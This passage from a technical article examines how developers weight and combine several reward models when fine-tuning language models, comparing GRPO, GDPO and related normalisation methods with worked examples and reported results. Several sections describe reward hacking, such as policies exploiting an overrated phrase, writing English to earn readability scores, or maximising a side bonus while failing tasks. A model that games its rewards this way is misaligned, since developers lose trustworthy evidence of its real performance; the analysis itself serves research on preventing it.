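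Many developers make the weights sum to 1, which can hide a change in how strongly the rewards affect the policy. Suppose the developer adds a third sub-reward for brevity and gives all three a weight of one third. If the three answers are equally brief, the new score favours none of them. But the weights on helpfulness and safety have dropped from 0.5 to 0.33, which has the same effect as raising β from 0.2 to 0.3, so the policy stays closer to its starting point on both qualities.

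The equivalence also depends on where the KL penalty is applied. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) describes a version that subtracts the penalty from each sub-reward before weighting. This makes no difference if the weights sum to 1. But doubling all the weights would then double the penalty too, so the best policy would stay the same.

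Equal weights produce equal behaviour only if the starting policy is balanced. If the starting policy writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, training with weights of 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety changes these to 68%, 21% and 11%. Making A and C equally likely would take weights of about 0.32 on helpfulness and 0.68 on safety. A developer who reads those weights as priorities would conclude that safety matters twice as much, when most of the difference offsets how much more often the starting policy writes A than C.

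### A weight is an exchange rate

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, illustrate weights with a mine that produces several minerals. Each weight is the price of a kilo of one mineral, and the weighted sum is the total value of the minerals mined. Similarly, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, one point of helpfulness counts as much as about 2.3 points of safety. Like prices, these weights can only be interpreted if we know the units, which here are one point of each reward.

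Suppose the developer replaces the safety model with one that scores from 0 to 10, so B now scores 4 and C scores 10. If the weights stay at 0.7/0.3, the probability of C rises from 10% to more than 99.9%, even though helpfulness still has the larger weight. The developer would have to cut the safety weight to 0.03 to restore the old behaviour.

Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt affect what the policy is trained towards, because the normalizer Z cancels any constant added to all of them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) points out that the reward with the larger variance dominates an unweighted sum.

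Reward models trained on comparisons share a unit, the log odds of a labeller's choice. But that unit measures how much labellers agree, and they may agree most about things that matter little. If 95% of labellers agree on which of two answers is neater, the answers' neatness scores differ by 2.9. If 60% agree on which is safer, their safety scores differ by 0.4. With equal weights, neatness counts about seven times as much as safety.

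A common remedy, which DeepMind used for Sparrow, is to divide each score by its standard deviation. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) does this with standard deviations measured on about 5% of the training set, then doubles the weight on the score for covering the right topics. If that score had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the length score had one of 0.3, the final weights would be 0.86 for topics and 0.14 for length. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also puts its rule checks and learned preference scores for medical answers on a common, fixed scale before weighting and combining them.

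After rescaling, a weight sets how much a typical difference in one quality counts relative to a typical difference in another. This makes the weights easier to interpret, but the size of a typical difference depends on the answers used to measure it. If nearly all of those answers were safe, the safety scores would have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it would make trivial differences in safety count as much as large differences in helpfulness.

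### Can a weighted sum reach every good trade-off?

A common objection to weighted sums is that no choice of weights can reach certain good trade-offs. Lu, Wang and colleagues write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) that fixed weights provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts, and *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) repeats the criticism.

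Answer B illustrates the objection. Neither A nor C beats it on both scores, so B is on the Pareto front among the three single answers. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, A totals w, C totals 1 − w, and B always totals 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so B never has the highest total. On a graph of helpfulness against safety, B lies below the straight line from A to C, where the front bends inward.

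The objection is correct when a system must choose one answer. If a developer generates several candidates and returns the one with the highest weighted sum, users will never see B when A and C are also available. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same can happen with any deterministic policy, meaning one that always acts the same way in the same situation.

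Language models usually sample their answers from a distribution, so a policy's average scores are the scores of the individual answers, weighted by their probabilities. Any two policies can be combined into a third that uses one with probability t and the other with probability 1 − t. Its average scores lie on the line segment between theirs, at a point determined by t. The set of attainable averages therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex.

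A convex set has no dents, so through any point on its edge one can draw a straight line with the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line gives weights for which no other point scores higher. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all stochastic policies are available, the policies that maximise a weighted sum of the rewards for some positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones.

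B is no exception, because it is no longer on the front. Writing A half the time and C the other half averages 0.5 on both scores, which beats B's 0.4. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example from 1982, in which three actions score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two, or choosing between them at random, beats always taking the third.

Even when every point has weights that fit it, a developer may not be able to use those weights to pick it. Without a KL penalty, equal weights give every mixture of A and C the same total of 0.5, while weights of 0.51 and 0.49 make A alone the best policy. Qiu and colleagues raise this as an objection to weighted sums even for random policies. A KL penalty largely solves the problem, because the best policy is then unique and changes smoothly with the weights. Moving the weights from 0.5/0.5 to 0.6/0.4 changes the odds of A against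 C from 1:1 to 2.7:1. However, the penalty also keeps the policy writing B some of the time, so with equal weights it averages 0.477 on each score instead of 0.5.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a convexity proof of this kind as the strongest theoretical defence of linear weights. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cautions that assuming access to every random policy may be unrealistic. A neural network has a limited number of parameters, so one trained on thousands of prompts may not be able to represent the ideal mixture for each.

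Lu, Wang and colleagues base their argument on this gap between theory and practice. They correctly argue that the relation between a network's parameters and its average scores is highly non-convex, which means that training can get stuck short of the best policy for the chosen weights. But the set of attainable averages needn't have a dent, because a language model can mix two kinds of answer by giving both a reasonable probability.

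Their experiments don't settle the question either. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Cutting the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 left accuracy almost unchanged (83.2% and 83.7%), while the average answer fell from 701 to 650 tokens. Fixed weights did worse than adaptive ones on many measures, but this could equally be due to a concave front or to slow or incomplete training.

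### When the average is the wrong target

The even mixture of A and C beats B on both averages, but half of its answers contain dangerous advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer cares about.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to evaluate a policy with several objectives. The first is to average the scores over many uses and then judge how good those averages are. This suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed. The second is to judge how good each outcome is and then average those judgments, which suits a patient who will have a treatment only once.

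The two methods agree if the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its scores, and can disagree otherwise. Suppose an answer is only as good as the lower of its two scores. If we average the scores first, the mixture of A and C is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4. If we judge each answer separately, A and C are both worth 0, so the mixture is worth 0 and B is still worth 0.4. Roijers and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, saying that flipping a coin to choose a treatment may be inappropriate. Someone with a wasps' nest is in the patient's position, because they get only one answer.

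Developers can miss this if they monitor only averages. In the example, training with equal weights raises both average helpfulness and average safety from 0.467 to 0.477. The share of dangerous answers also rises, from 33% to 38%, because the policy moves away from B towards both extremes. Developers could detect this rise by tracking the share of answers below some safety level.

Some harms depend on totals. Mertens and colleagues give the example of workers handling toxic substances. A large dose in one day, the total over a month or long-term exposure can harm them, and the paper argues that a responsible employer has to consider all of these at once. A developer is in a similar position, because one dangerous answer can hurt someone by itself, while the stereotyping DeepMind measured in Sparrow appears only across many replies.

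### A weight multiplies errors too

So far we have assumed that the scores are correct, but a learned sub-reward is the true score plus an error, and the weight w multiplies both. In the formula, overrating an answer by e multiplies its odds against correctly scored answers by exp(w·e/β). With β at 0.2 and an error of 0.5, the factor is 2.1 for a weight of 0.3 and 5.8 for a weight of 0.7.

Large errors on rare answers are worse. A fourth answer, D, is useless and unsafe, so its true scores are both 0, but the helpfulness model gives it 5 because it contains a phrase that the model overrates. The starting policy writes D once in a million answers. The table shows how often the best policy would write it.

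| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Best policy's probability of D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 73% |

Small changes in the weight have such a large effect because the weight is inside an exponential. In practice, the policy might never write an answer this rare during training, in which case no reward can reinforce it. The policy is more likely to write one if the run is longer or the flaw is more common.

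The KL penalty limits this kind of exploitation only if very large errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values occur much more often than under a bell curve. Limiting the size of each score helps more directly. If the helpfulness model couldn't score above 1, a weight of 0.7 could multiply D's odds by at most 33, so D would still be extremely rare. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists transformations that bound or reshape scores before a developer combines them.

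A developer choosing weights should consider how reliable each sub-reward is as well as how much the quality it measures matters. Suppose the errors in the helpfulness and safety scores are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of 0.11 if helpfulness is weighted 0.7 and safety 0.3, and 0.21 if the weights are reversed. If safety is the priority but the safety model is poor, increasing its weight trains the policy more strongly towards that model's mistakes, so the developer would have to improve the model first.

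There is little direct evidence on this. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), on training image generators with several rewards, divides reward models into strong and weak by how well they predict human preferences. It hypothesizes that weak ones are easier to exploit. Wang's experiments with frozen judges are consistent with this, since the less skilled judges were generally easier to fool, though each policy had only one judge.

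Looking for the Pareto front of the measured scores doesn't protect against such errors. D is on that front because no other answer has as high a helpfulness score. More generally, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) states that Pareto optimality among the measured rewards isn't sufficient when the true reward is unknown.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fixed weights can cause problems even if every sub-reward is valid. Very different sets of scores can have the same total, as A and C do with equal weights, and the policy can settle on whichever is easier to produce. If C is easier to learn, the policy may tell everyone to call a professional. This is a fault only if the developer doesn't consider A and C equally good. In that case, the fault is in the weights, or in the decision to use a sum at all, and not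 in the scores.

### What happens when developers vary the weights

The formula predicts how a small change in one weight should affect every quality. Raising wᵢ by a small amount d changes the best policy's average for sub-reward j by about

d · Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / β

where Cov is the covariance of the two scores over the policy's answers. In the wasps' nest example with equal weights, raising the weight on helpfulness by 0.01 raises average helpfulness by 0.0097 and lowers average safety by 0.0095. The covariance of a score with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so raising one weight alone can't lower that quality's own average. Other qualities can move either way.

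Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured such a trade-off in *When Rewards Disagree*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find when an event happens in a video, rewarding it for correct formatting, success at the task and short answers. An answer counted as right if the stretch of video it named overlapped the correct one by at least half. GRPO rescales the combined reward within each group, so only the ratios between the rewards' weights matter.

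| Weights (format, task, length) | Right answers | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 tokens |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 tokens |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 tokens |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 tokens |

Each row averages three training runs, and where Li and colleagues report the variation between runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A moderate reward for brevity cut the length by a fifth without reducing accuracy. Quadrupling that weight halved the remaining length but lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Both results are consistent with the formula, since the shorter answers may be the more accurate ones while the model is still wordy, and the less accurate ones once it is already concise.

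The run with equal weights is less informative about length, because it also doubled the weight on formatting relative to the task. It was also a poor choice, because a developer could get the same average length of 846 tokens, with an accuracy of about 42.0%, by sending 18% of questions to the model in the last row and the rest to the model in the second. Mixing the models makes sense here because the cost of running a model depends on the average length.

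Increasing the weight on a quality doesn't always improve it. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) varied the weights on accuracy and on using few tools, as part of a more elaborate training method. With a small Qwen2.5 model, raising the weight on accuracy from 0.2 to 0.6 increased accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 71.5% to 80.0%, and average tool calls from 0.6 to 0.9. At a weight of 0.8, the model averaged 1.1 tool calls and accuracy was 78.7%. That drop is only six or seven problems, so it may be noise, but the extra tool calls didn't improve accuracy.

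*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a much larger reversal in models trained to write descriptions of business processes. Giving syntax 60% of the weight lowered the syntax score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.662, compared with 0.926 for a reward without this emphasis. The lower weights on the other scores could explain part of the drop if those scores also favoured well-formed output. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had left the model near one good way of writing, and that the weighted reward moved it away from there without giving it a way to reach a better one. With a Qwen model, extra weight partly worked as intended, but always had side effects on other qualities.

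The formula describes the policy that perfect training would reach, but these results show that real runs can end up far from it. Developers therefore need to test weights by training with them.

### Who should set the weights, and on what evidence?

Research on combining rewards often doesn't address how to choose the weights. Ghari and colleagues, for instance, assume that the weights are known. In practice, a developer can fit them to people's overall preferences, try several sets and compare the results, or let users choose.

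Fitting starts from pairs of answers for which people have picked the better one overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that people prefer answer A to answer B should be

w₁(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + … + wₖ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

and a logistic regression finds the weights that best match the choices. Suppose 73% of people prefer C to A, which means log odds of 1, and people are evenly split between A and B. The weights that fit are 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

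The fit can also show that a weighted sum is the wrong formula. If most people preferred B to A and most also preferred B to C, no positive weights could reproduce both preferences, because B's weighted total is always lower than at least one of the others. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each mineral to two richer sites with one mineral each. This preference is reasonable, but no set of mineral prices would produce it.

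Fitted weights reflect the priorities of the people who made the comparisons, including any tendency to reward confident or pleasant answers. They also partly reflect how accurate the reward models are, because a noisy score predicts those people's choices less well and usually gets a smaller weight. This gives some protection against amplifying errors, but only those that show up in the comparison data. For example, the helpfulness model's huge error on D wouldn't affect the fit if none of the pairs contained D.

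Trying several sets of weights lets people judge finished policies. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. Many people who couldn't say how many points of safety one point of helpfulness is worth could read 50 answers from each of four models and say which model they would release. Committee members with different priorities may also agree on a model without agreeing on the weights.

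The drawback is the number of training runs, which is 11 for two weights that sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, 66 for three weights and 1,001 for five. To compare the resulting policies, the developer also needs evidence other than the rewards used in training. With weights of 0.7/0.3 and D among the possible answers, the average helpfulness score would be almost 4, even though no honest answer scores above 1. A developer who compared policies by that score would pick the policy whose answers are useless 73% of the time.

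Letting users choose the weights avoids imposing one set on everyone. Shi and colleagues train one model per reward, then combine the models' next-token predictions using the product rule and the user's chosen weights. They tested 11 settings with two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models trained to write summaries, one for quality and one for faithfulness, without further training. The trade-offs were generally better than those from training a new policy for each setting, but for harmlessness and humour, training new policies worked better. Reward models scored the answers in both cases, so the results don't show whether people would prefer them.

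*One Model for All* (2026) instead trains one model that takes the weights as an input. Its examples show that the same weights can produce different answers from different systems, so a user would have to experiment with each system to learn what its settings do. With a weight of 0.91 on harmlessness, its model simply gave the name when asked who the superhero Green Arrow really is. Another system with the same weights gave the same name but said that it wasn't certain and that the user should check.

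*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) shows how the weight on harmlessness changed a model's response to a request for an explicit sex scene. With a weight of 0.8, the model just refused. With a weight of 0.5, it declined but offered to help with a romantic scene instead.

Letting users set the weights works well for qualities such as length, tone and humour, where the person who sets the weight is also the one affected by the result. It works less well for safety, because the people most likely to lower the safety weight include those who want help harming others. Shi and colleagues' method even accepts negative weights, which would let a user make answers less safe on purpose. A developer who offers such controls would need to fix the safety weight or set a minimum for it, and would still have to justify that number to people who never use the model.

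## How does the training algorithm change the weights in practice?

GRPO rescales the combined reward within each group of answers. The weight that a sub-reward has in training therefore differs from the weight the developer set, because it also depends on how the answers in that group score.

### Weight times spread

Suppose a developer scores solutions to a mathematics problem for correctness and clarity, and adds the two scores with equal weights of 1.

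| Solution | Correctness | Clarity | Total | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 1.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.09 |

The correctness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the clarity scores one of 0.05. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two scores after subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, and let σ be the standard deviation of the totals. Each advantage is then

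A = (w₁σ₁/σ) · z₁ + (w₂σ₂/σ) · z₂

Here σ is 0.5025, so A is 0.995z₁ + 0.0995z₂. Correctness has ten times the effect on A that clarity has, even though the weights are equal, because the solutions differ by a whole point on correctness and only a tenth of a point on clarity. One point of clarity still counts as much as one point of correctness. The spreads, and so the ratio, could be quite different on another problem.

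Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *MO-GRPO*. When sub-rewards are uncorrelated and groups are very large, each sub-reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total reward's. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote in English instead of Japanese and still scored 0.99 for readability. Normalising each reward separately gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini preferred these translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons, and preferred GRPO's to the untrained model's in 35.6%.

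The change helped because it reduced the influence of the readability reward, which was easy to exploit. If the easily exploited reward had been the one with the smaller spread, the same change would have increased its influence.

The advantages also depend on how the sub-rewards vary together. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. If two sub-rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their total has a standard deviation of 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, 1 when they are perfectly correlated, and 0.5 when their correlation is −0.5. An answer that beats the group's average total by 1 point then gets an advantage of 1.41, 1 or 2, respectively. The correlation therefore changes the size of the whole update for that prompt, but not the relative weights of the sub-rewards.

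### When every answer ties on the main reward

If all four solutions are correct, correctness contributes nothing to the advantages. The totals then differ only because of the clarity scores, so their standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the advantages become 1 and −1. A difference of 0.1 points in clarity now moves the policy about as much as the difference between a correct and an incorrect solution did before.

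Lowering the weight on clarity doesn't help, because GRPO divides the differences between totals by the totals' standard deviation. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.01 shrinks both by a factor of 100. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same problem with a small penalty for long reasoning. The penalty pushed training towards minor savings in length on problems the model could already solve. The remedy was to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

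Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a more damaging case. Agents in ALFWorld's household tasks earned 10 for success and an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The extra reward could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. But early in training, all the attempts in a group often failed, so the predictions had a large effect on the advantages. The agents eventually predicted almost perfectly and completed almost no tasks. Success ended at 1% or less for every coefficient tried on the extra reward, from 0.01 to 0.1. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level reached without the extra reward.

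However, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as a useful adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where rewards vary less. But the division also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so for the same amount of noise in the scores, a prompt with a hundredth of the variance has a bound 100 times as high.

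### Normalising before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem with adding the rewards first. Suppose a task has two tests, each giving a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the policy writes two answers per prompt. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both instead, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so an answer that passes both tests gets the same advantage as an answer that passes one.

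Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), changes the order of the calculation:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and every answer gets a score for each sub-reward.
2. For each sub-reward, GDPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. It multiplies the results by the developer's weights and adds them.
4. It subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divides by their standard deviation.

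After the third step, the better answer has an advantage of 0.71 if it passes one test and 1.41 if it passes both. The fourth step stops the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed without it. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalising each reward separately and adding the results, but without the fourth step.

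GRPO without the division would also separate the two cases, giving the better answer advantages of 0.5 and 1. But with the other answers fixed, it gives every combination of scores with the same sum the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is true of any method that adds the rewards before normalising, because the scores affect the advantage only through their sum. An image caption that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.3 and 0.9. Separate normalisation can give the two captions different advantages.

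As with answers A and C about the wasps' nest, losing the distinction between the two captions matters only if the developer considers one better than the other. Separate normalisation ranks the first caption higher if accuracy varies less than completeness within the group, and the second higher if accuracy varies more, though the developer chose neither order.

Normalising each reward separately also discards information. Suppose a group has only two answers. The first scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.50 for clarity, and the second scores 0.2 and 0.51. Each normalised score is either 0.71 or −0.71, whatever the size of the gap, so with equal weights the answers tie. Adding the scores before normalising puts the first answer well ahead.

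GDPO also doesn't always recover a signal when the totals tie. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The second set of scores is the first with the 0s and 1s swapped, so if the weights are equal, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

### How GDPO performed

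Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. For tool use, they trained two Qwen2.5 models with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points higher in accuracy and 0.6 points higher in format with GDPO than with GRPO.

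They also tried GRPO without the division. The smaller model then reached 29.3% accuracy but never used the right format. This may be because the division magnifies format differences when all the answers tie on correctness, which would make it useful in this case.

In the mathematics experiments, three models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on AIME was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit.

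On coding tasks with two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were about the same, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

BalCapRL's captioning results favour GDPO's separate normalisation more strongly. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with separate rewards for correctness, completeness and good writing. Its DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, rose from 43.3 to 52.0 when they normalised each reward separately and fell to 38.0 when they added the rewards before normalising. Scores on two other captioning benchmarks also rose with separate normalisation and fell without it.

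### Lower weights or a conditional reward?

In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Liu and colleagues tried to give correctness more priority in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. The share clearly increased only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

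They had more success with a length reward given only for correct answers. With two separate rewards of equal weight, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. With the conditional reward, a short correct answer scores 2, a long correct one 1 and any wrong one 0, so the model gains nothing by shortening a wrong answer.

| Training | Condition for the length reward | AIME accuracy | Overlong answers |
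| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Short | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Short | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Short and correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Short and correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With either algorithm, the condition raised accuracy by more than 3 points and allowed more long answers. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects, since lowering the weight on the conditional reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers. Unlike GDPO, the condition changes the objective itself and not just how training optimizes it.

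### What separate normalisation costs

GDPO effectively divides each weight by that sub-reward's spread within the group. In the example with spreads of 0.5 for correctness and 0.05 for clarity, the two have equal influence, so one point of clarity counts as much as ten points of correctness. On a prompt where the spreads are equal, one point of each counts the same. Because this ratio changes from prompt to prompt and during training, the updates don't follow the gradient of any fixed weighted sum of the rewards.

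For pass-or-fail rewards, it is possible to work out what they follow instead. If the policy passes a test with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Before the final batch step, and in very large groups, the gradient for that reward is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

where ∇p is the ordinary gradient of the pass rate. The factor multiplying ∇p is 2 when the policy passes half the time and about 10 when it passes 99% of the time. A further gain on a nearly mastered test therefore counts about five times as much as the same gain on one that the policy passes half the time. In smaller groups this happens in bursts. With 16 answers and a pass rate of 99%, about 85% of groups all pass and contribute nothing. But if one answer fails, its normalised score is −3.87, whereas a failure in a group where half the answers pass gets −1.

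*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to care for people with dementia, notes that GDPO gives large advantages to a reward that varies little but has a consistent signal, such as one for safety violations. A developer may want this, because a rare dangerous answer should have a large effect on training. However, the same calculation would magnify a rare formatting mistake just as much.

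Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, illustrate the problem with an example in which GDPO ranks one answer above another that has a higher correctness score, because the first does better on a format reward that is already near its maximum. Their method reduces a reward's weight as its average nears the maximum. It achieved higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, although each setting had only one training run.

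### Later tests of GDPO

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found GDPO helpful in training an image generator with two rewards, one for matching the prompt and one for human preference. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other, while GDPO raised both. Hu and colleagues saw less benefit in code generation with seven rewards. Average pass rates for GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 points for three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest, which had 7 billion parameters.

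*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported a severe failure when training two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | 4B: accuracy | 4B: within limit | 8B: accuracy | 8B: within limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Add, then normalise | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
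| Normalise, then add | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |

With GDPO, the models kept their answers short but solved fewer problems than before training. Separate normalisation doesn't seem to be the cause, because the method in the third row also uses it and has almost the same accuracy as the one in the second. According to Jiang and colleagues, GDPO differs from the third-row method in its final step, which normalises over the whole batch. If most groups in a batch tie, the batch has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies the advantages in the few remaining groups. That could explain the failure, but Liu and colleagues found that the same step made training more stable. Repeating both experiments with and without this step would help settle the disagreement.

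Hu and colleagues keep the weighted sum and change only what GRPO divides by. They replace the covariances in the variance formula with correlations, which don't depend on the units of the rewards. If all the answers tie on every reward except clarity, the divisor is 1, so a difference of 0.1 in clarity stays at 0.1. In the code experiments, the average pass rate was 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than the better of GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes.

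*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons and logs from reinforcement learning runs, adds a little evidence from practice. It lists four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single combined reward, though one ran out of memory, so these weren't clean comparisons. The collection recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct answers, much like the conditional length reward.

Most newer methods change how they combine the rewards' advantages, according to *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026). *SAW* (2026), for example, adjusts the weights during training.

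### When a higher total lowers one of its parts

Training can raise the combined reward while one of the sub-rewards falls. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) measure how often this happens. They count a run as showing interference if one score falls from its peak by more than both the usual noise and 15% of its range, while another score improves.

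They trained three small models, two Qwen2.5 and one Qwen3, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. For each model they tried ten ways of combining the rewards, including a new one they had devised. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on the Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the score that fell. With GRPO, interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs, 20 of them on the Qwen2.5 models.

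To check that the other rewards were responsible, Lu and Jiang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on accuracy alone. Its accuracy fell 5.9 points from its peak, ending at 53.5%. With all three rewards weighted equally, accuracy fell 14.1 points from its peak, ending at 35.9%. Both final scores are far above the 2% that the model scored before training, so the interference undid only part of the gain.

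The conciseness reward probably made the problem worse. An answer earned it if it was shorter than the average answer generated so far in training. As answers got shorter, the average fell, so later answers had to be even shorter to earn the reward. With all three rewards, the average length fell from 989 tokens to 113. In a summarisation task with a similar reward, the summaries shrank to about four tokens. With a fixed limit, like the 4,000 tokens in Liu and colleagues' experiments, shortening an answer that is already within the limit earns no extra reward. Developers who use fixed limits may therefore not see such a high rate of interference.

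### The covariance explanation

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a formula for the effect of one small, idealised update. If s is the combined score and η the step size, the average of sub-reward m changes by approximately

η · Cov(r_m, s) = η · (w₁Cov(r_m, r₁) + … + wₖCov(r_m, rₖ))

where the covariances are over the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged across prompts. A sub-reward improves if the answers with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on it.

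Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.1 with brevity. If each has a weight of 0.5, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075, so accuracy improves. If accuracy has a weight of 0.2 and brevity 0.8, that covariance is 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, so accuracy falls. The covariances change as the policy changes, so the same weights can improve accuracy early in training and lower it later.

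The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In an instruction-following task, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on about 42% of prompts, and helpfulness ended slightly below its starting level. In the mathematics task, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell from about 50% to 36%. Lu and Jiang attribute this mismatch to the formula describing only a single step, but accuracy couldn't fall over many steps if every step raised it. The decline must come from things the formula leaves out, such as larger steps, differences between training and test problems, or updates on one prompt changing the answers to another.

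Conflicting gradients don't seem to be the cause either, since the gradients for the different rewards mostly didn't point in opposing directions. Lu and Jiang suggest that training may also stall near solutions that favour the easy rewards, particularly if the model rarely produces the best answer. They prove that training avoids this under certain conditions, but checking those conditions on a modern language model would take too much computation.

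### Raising the weight of a reward that falls behind

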